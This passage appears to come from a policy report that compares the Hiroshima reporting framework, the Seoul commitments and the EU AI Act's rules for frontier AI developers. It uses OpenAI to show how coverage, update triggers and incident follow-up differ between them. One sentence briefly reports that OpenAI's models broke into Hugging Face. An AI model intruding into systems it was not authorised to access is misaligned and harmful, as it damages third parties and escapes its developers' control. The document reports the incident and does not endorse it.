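The OECD treats this breadth as a benefit. Its 2025 analysis of the first reports covered advisory, research and educational institutions as well as technology companies, according to Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025). A reasonable argument for this breadth is that organisations that use AI carelessly can also do damage, and small ones may learn from how larger ones manage risk. But it makes the list almost useless for identifying the developers the Code's first sentence describes.

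Fujitsu and Salesforce are between these extremes. Both are large technology companies that offer AI products, but neither has a model known to be near the frontier. When such a company builds a product on somebody else's model, the AI Act's rules for systems apply. According to the European Commission, national authorities usually enforce those rules, while the AI Office handles systems whose provider also made the underlying model. A company like Salesforce could therefore describe itself to the OECD as working on advanced AI but have no contact with the EU's supervisors of advanced models.

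### Seoul signatories without a frontier model

The Seoul text, as AGORA reproduces it, covers only frontier models and systems, so a signatory without one has nothing to test or withhold from release under the commitments.

The promise to publish a safety framework is harder to set aside, because it had a fixed deadline, the February 2025 summit in France, and a company can write a framework before it has a model that needs one. Magic roughly did this in its July 2024 policy, which delays full testing until its models reach a set score. But the framework is meant to show how a company handles frontier models, and a company with none could say that it has nothing to show. The better reading is probably that it should still publish, since the company would also use the framework to explain how it will recognise its first frontier model.

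Many signatories of the Seoul Commitments had not published a safety policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, counted 12 companies with published policies in December 2025. The eight signatories missing from its list were 01.ai, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. METR may have left out documents that some of them published under other names.

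The lack of a frontier model is a plausible explanation for Samsung or IBM, but a weaker one for Zhipu, whose models have been among the best with open weights. Mistral AI's position is odd for another reason. It signed the EU's safety chapter, which also calls for a safety framework, so it has accepted much the same task twice.

### OpenAI under three sets of rules

All three instruments cover OpenAI, but each calls for a description of something different, includes a different set of models and has a different trigger for updates.

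| | Hiroshima report | Seoul commitments | EU AI Act, upper tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| What OpenAI describes | Its practices as an organisation | Its safety framework and how it applies it | Each systemic-risk model |
| Which models it includes | Those it considers advanced | Those it considers frontier AI | General-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP, or designated ones, for the EU market |
| What leads to an update | Twelve months passing | A new frontier model, or a change to the framework | A new model, a serious incident or a request from the Commission |
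| Who sees it | The public | The public, with some details withheld | Mostly the AI Office |

In the Hiroshima report, OpenAI answers questions about how the company manages risk. The OECD based the form on the Code's eleven actions, and a single report covers the whole company, however many models it has. Under the EU AI Act, OpenAI has to notify the Commission about each systemic-risk model and keep technical documentation on it. Under the Seoul commitments, OpenAI publishes one company-wide framework and applies it to each frontier model.

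The three sets of models overlap only partly. OpenAI's best chatbot models would be in all three. A small model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be subject only to the EU's lower-tier duties, and a Seoul signatory could reasonably leave it out of its commitments if it was well behind the frontier.

Epoch AI thought in 2025 that OpenAI had probably trained its video generator, Sora, with more than 10^25 FLOP, though it called this speculative. The Commission's criterion for general-purpose models includes those that generate video from text. If Epoch AI was right, the EU would therefore presume that Sora carried systemic risk unless OpenAI persuaded the Commission otherwise. Sora hardly fits the Seoul definition, which requires a model to perform a wide variety of tasks. The Hiroshima Code's reference to generative AI could include Sora if it was among the most advanced systems.

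The timing of updates also varies. Suppose OpenAI decides in June 2026 to do a pre-training run of 10^26 FLOP for a new flagship model, which it plans to release in January 2027.

- Under the AI Act, it has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will pass the threshold, so in June or July 2026.
- Under the Seoul commitments, it has to assess the model's risks before deployment, and earlier where appropriate.
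- Under the OECD's twelve-month rule, its next Hiroshima report is due in October 2027, nine months after the release. (The Hiroshima Code itself asks for a transparency report on each significant new release, but OpenAI could publish that on its own site.)

If OpenAI instead released an improved version from an existing pre-training run, the Commission would treat it as the same model, and OpenAI would not need to submit a new notification. OpenAI's own framework could still require tests, because its April 2025 version covers minor updates that prove unexpectedly capable.

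The twelve-month rule is also less strict in practice. The OECD published OpenAI's two reports almost 18 months apart, and Anthropic's on the same dates. The OECD was replacing its form during that time, which may explain the delay. Under the pilot's rules, the OECD may remove an organisation from its list of recognised participants if it lets more than a year pass between reports, but old reports stay online.

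The frameworks differ most in what happens after an incident. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the Commission, according to Uuk, asked the company how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and how it had changed its safety practices. The OECD had no reason to request information before the next report, and the Seoul commitments created no body that could request it.

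### One document or three

OpenAI can reuse much of its existing safety work under the EU's code. In July 2026, it published an account of how its safety, security and transparency practices fit the code, according to *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026). The code calls for signatories to define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one level that the model has not reached. METR's comparison suggests that OpenAI can reuse its work because its framework already has "High" and "Critical" capability levels, each with its own safeguards.

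A good framework written for the Seoul commitments can still need additions to meet EU requirements. In METR's December 2025 comparison, OpenAI's framework covered biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. The Commission also lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that providers must address. Google's framework tracked it as a category, but OpenAI's did not.

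The Hiroshima Code is even broader. CAIDP lists the Code's eleven actions, which include marking the origin of AI-generated content, using AI for global challenges and developing technical standards. Developers have little reason to discuss any of these in a framework about severe risks. The OECD also requires organisations to answer every question on its form, so submitting an existing framework would not be enough.

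Confidentiality also prevents developers from submitting the same document to the OECD and the Commission's AI Office. The OECD publishes each report in full and tells organisations to leave out confidential and proprietary information. The notification to the Commission must include an estimate of the model's training compute, which most leading developers keep secret.

A developer in OpenAI's position would probably do best to keep one internal safety framework and base all three sets of documents on it. This would avoid contradictions, which are easy to spot when two of the three sets are public. The developer would still need a separate record of which models each instrument covers.

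Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what it costs a developer to comply with all three. The Commission says that signing the EU code of practice will reduce a provider's administrative burden compared with proving compliance in other ways, but it doesn't estimate by how much. The OECD simplified its form for smaller organisations, which implies that some had found the first version burdensome.

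Some organisations think reporting is worth the effort. Those that took part in the Hiroshima process described several internal benefits, according to the *Reporting Framework* from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. But they volunteered, and a company that expected the work to outweigh the benefits would probably not have reported.

What organisations did after their first report is somewhat better evidence. Of the 19 in the first Hiroshima group, 14 had reported again by the end of November 2026, if the unnamed American entry is Google's. They include the school and at least one small consultancy, so a Hiroshima report cannot be very burdensome. Three of the other five, SoftBank, KYP.ai and Preferred Networks, had pledged to use the new form but had not yet done so. But the EU's upper tier requires model testing, security measures and incident reports as well as paperwork,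 and a provider that finds this too burdensome can't skip a year.
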